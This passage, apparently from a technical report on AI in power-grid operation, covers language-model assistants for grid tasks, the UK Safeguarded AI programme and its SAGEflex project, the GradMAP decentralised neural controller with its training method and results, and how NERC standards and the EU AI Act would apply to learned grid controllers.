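Rojas and colleagues compared language models with and without tools on wind forecasting, electric vehicle charging, power flow analysis and contingency diagnosis. In the charging task, the model with a solver matched the solver's optimal schedule. When the model worked out the schedule alone, the energy that drivers requested but did not receive was 7.5 to 9.5 times as high as with the solver. All of the accuracy came from the solver, so any advantage of adding a language model lies in the time an engineer saves setting up the calculation and reading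 the results.

Contingency diagnosis is closer to control-room work. On this task, the assistant repaired 17 of 39 cases (44%) and reduced total violations by 52.3%. Some of the other 22 cases may have had no solution, as when bus 3 in the example depends on a single remaining line. Even so, a tool with this success rate is useful for suggesting repairs to an engineer but far from ready to carry them out unsupervised.

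Several other assistants follow a similar pattern. GridMind connects language models to programs for OPF and contingency analysis, and Grid-Agent tests proposed repairs in an isolated simulation. These assistants match or approach the solvers on individual tasks, but Rojas and colleagues note that they are hard to compare because they have no common test. The test they propose would measure usefulness, numerical correctness, cost, delay, and whether the assistant reports results faithfully and fails safely.

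### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that AI could run physical systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety, rather than only a check on each answer. In August 2024 it invited proposals for applications and listed energy first among the candidate fields. The suggested uses included real-time dispatch, stabilising the grid's phase, forecasting demand and keeping network models up to date as homes add solar panels.

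ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for a first phase and planned to spend more than £8 million on a second. The first-phase teams were to study users' needs and write models and specifications by hand. In the second phase, a few of them would use the programme's AI tools to build a product. ARIA's stretch goal was for an operator in a safety-critical field to be using such a system in practice by 2028.

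A suitable field needed settled science, reasonably predictable behaviour and an existing method to compare against. Grids largely meet these conditions, except for equipment, such as inverters, that runs proprietary software.

One of the funded projects was SAGEflex, dated 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026 (University of Oxford, *SAGEflex*). Morstyn, who also worked on the data-centre research described earlier, led it with Jakob Foerster, a specialist in multi-agent reinforcement learning. They wanted to coordinate millions of batteries, heat pumps and electric vehicles, too many for a central program to dispatch. The announced aim was to give grid operators confidence in learned control of this kind (University of Oxford, 2025). The team planned to create a graded set of test problems, build a software platform for training and testing agents, and extend the platform to ARIA's scheme for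 checking AI.

### GradMAP: a thousand homes without a central controller

The project's main method for distribution networks is GradMAP. Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) used it to train 1,000 small neural networks, one for each home on a 123-bus feeder. Each home had a battery, a heat pump or a small generator. Every 15 minutes, the home's neural network took eight local values as input, including the price of power, the outdoor temperature and the voltage, and set the device's power. The homes did not communicate with one another or with a control centre.

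They learned to cooperate during training, when a program simulated the whole feeder with the AC equations for all three phases. To adjust the neural networks, the program had to know how each home's power affects voltage. The AC solver finds the voltage *v* by repeating a calculation, Φ, until the answer stops changing, so the final voltage satisfies *v* = Φ(*v*, *s*), where *s* is the power drawn or supplied. For a single bus, differentiating both sides gives

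$$\frac{dv}{ds}=\frac{\partial\Phi/\partial s}{1-\partial\Phi/\partial v}$$

and the whole feeder needs the matrix version of the same formula. The program can therefore work from the final voltage alone, without retracing every step of the solver. It also reused each set of derivatives for 80 small updates, while limiting how far the neural networks' outputs could move from the point where the derivatives were accurate. Training took about 15 minutes on one GPU. The closest competing method needed three to five times as long to reach the same cost.

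Voltage limits enter training as a penalty. After each round, the program updates the weight of the penalty, λ, according to the average violation, *V*:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\ \lambda+\alpha V)$$

The penalty grows as long as violations continue, but this does not guarantee that they will stop. On one test day, neural networks trained without the penalty let voltage reach 1.0862 pu, 0.0362 pu above the limit of 1.05 pu. With the penalty, the worst excess was 0.0095 pu, and the day's cost rose about 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724.

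Over 31 test days, all in January, operating with GradMAP cost about 12% less than a simple baseline that left batteries idle and ran generators at full power. Its violations were among the lowest of the methods tested. The January results give little evidence of how GradMAP would perform around noon on sunny summer days, when rooftop panels are most likely to push voltage too high. Zhou and colleagues also left out limits on line current, because voltage is usually the tighter limit on such feeders.

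GradMAP has no formal guarantee, and one would be difficult to add. A verifier would have to handle neural networks with a total of 8,000 inputs and 16,000 hidden neurons, and also carry its bounds through the repeated power flow calculation. That calculation also kept Giraud and colleagues from proving line limits for neural networks that predict power.

Checking each action is no easier, because a shield needs all the proposed actions together to predict the voltages, and the homes never send their actions anywhere. A more practical safeguard might be a fixed local rule that overrides the neural network when the home's own voltage is too high. The monotone voltage controllers described earlier would be a natural choice, since their stability proof holds when each device acts on local measurements.

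PSAL Oxford lists GradMAP and the data-centre frequency response as the two key outputs of SAGEflex, and claims a formal guarantee for neither. Existing grid guarantees come from other research and hold for specific models. Examples are Giraud and colleagues' proof about line currents on a 57-bus grid and the handover rule for a small microgrid.

### A change of direction

In November 2025, while SAGEflex was still running, ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand of its Safeguarded AI programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, and he thought it would soon acquire many of the abilities the strand was supposed to develop. A dedicated machine-learning team therefore seemed much less valuable than when the programme began, and he thought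 it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team.

The programme later dropped the second funding round for physical systems, though Ammann's team let the first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few. The £18 million went towards tools for writing and checking proofs. The revised thesis, published in May 2026, had cybersecurity as its first application. This reversed the 2024 call, which had left out verified software because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable.

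The thesis still lists dispatch, forecasting and transmission planning as possible applications. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether to hold another funding round for applications before then. The programme therefore looks unlikely to produce a learned grid controller that is in practical use by 2028.

The new focus could still help grids. Dalrymple's leading idea in the 2025 interview was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure that once communicated over dedicated wires and now uses the internet. It could stop an intruder from sending false commands to a substation, but it would not show whether a genuine command was safe for the grid.

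The thesis also lists firmware for power electronics. This might be more useful to a grid verifier, because a proof about the firmware could provide the missing bound on how an inverter responds to a fault.

### North American rules

NERC's operating standards assign duties to companies and certified staff, whatever software they use. A transmission operator must act to keep its area reliable and assess the state of its grid at least every 30 minutes. NERC defines an "operating instruction" as a command by operating personnel. An AI tool may recommend opening a line, but the instruction comes from a person, and the company answers to the regulator for the result. PJM intends to keep the operator in charge, which these rules already allow.

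An AI that acts alone would face more scrutiny. If it trips generators, sheds load or switches lines when it detects predefined conditions, it would probably count as a remedial action scheme. The reliability coordinator must review such a scheme before it enters service, and planners must evaluate it at least every five years, including what would happen if one faulty component made it act at the wrong time. The owner needs a new review after any functional change. Retraining a neural network would arguably be such a change, so a controller that learns continuously would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

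NERC's cybersecurity standards require protection for computer equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. That would normally include a dispatch controller, but it would exclude a program that reads connection applications.

When software is at fault, a regulator may deal with the plant's owner rather than the software's supplier, as happened after the British blackout of August 2019. The company that ran the Hornsea wind farm agreed to pay after its control system disconnected the plant. A contract might let an owner recover such a sum from a supplier.

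### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned dispatch program seems to meet the second condition, because a bad dispatch can cause a blackout.

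The Act's introductory recitals describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but that it does not need in order to function. A shield that blocks unsafe actions fits this description well, but a dispatch program does not, because a grid cannot run without dispatch. On that reading, the Act would cover the shield more clearly than the dispatch program it checks. Recitals are not binding, so a cautious company would treat both as high-risk.

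The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build in automatic logging and design it so that people can oversee it. The grid company that uses the system must assign competent staff to oversee it and generally keep the logs for at least six months. These duties address much of what utilities say they lack for auditing. They do not require a formal proof of safety, and for electricity supply the maker assesses its own compliance without an outside body.

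The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Most systems in use before the duties begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

A grid company can also take on the maker's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system. Grid companies would often want to retrain a purchased neural network on their own grid, since a dispatch network trained for one set of lines is of little use on another. If the retraining goes beyond what the maker assessed, the company becomes legally responsible for the controller's design as well as its use.
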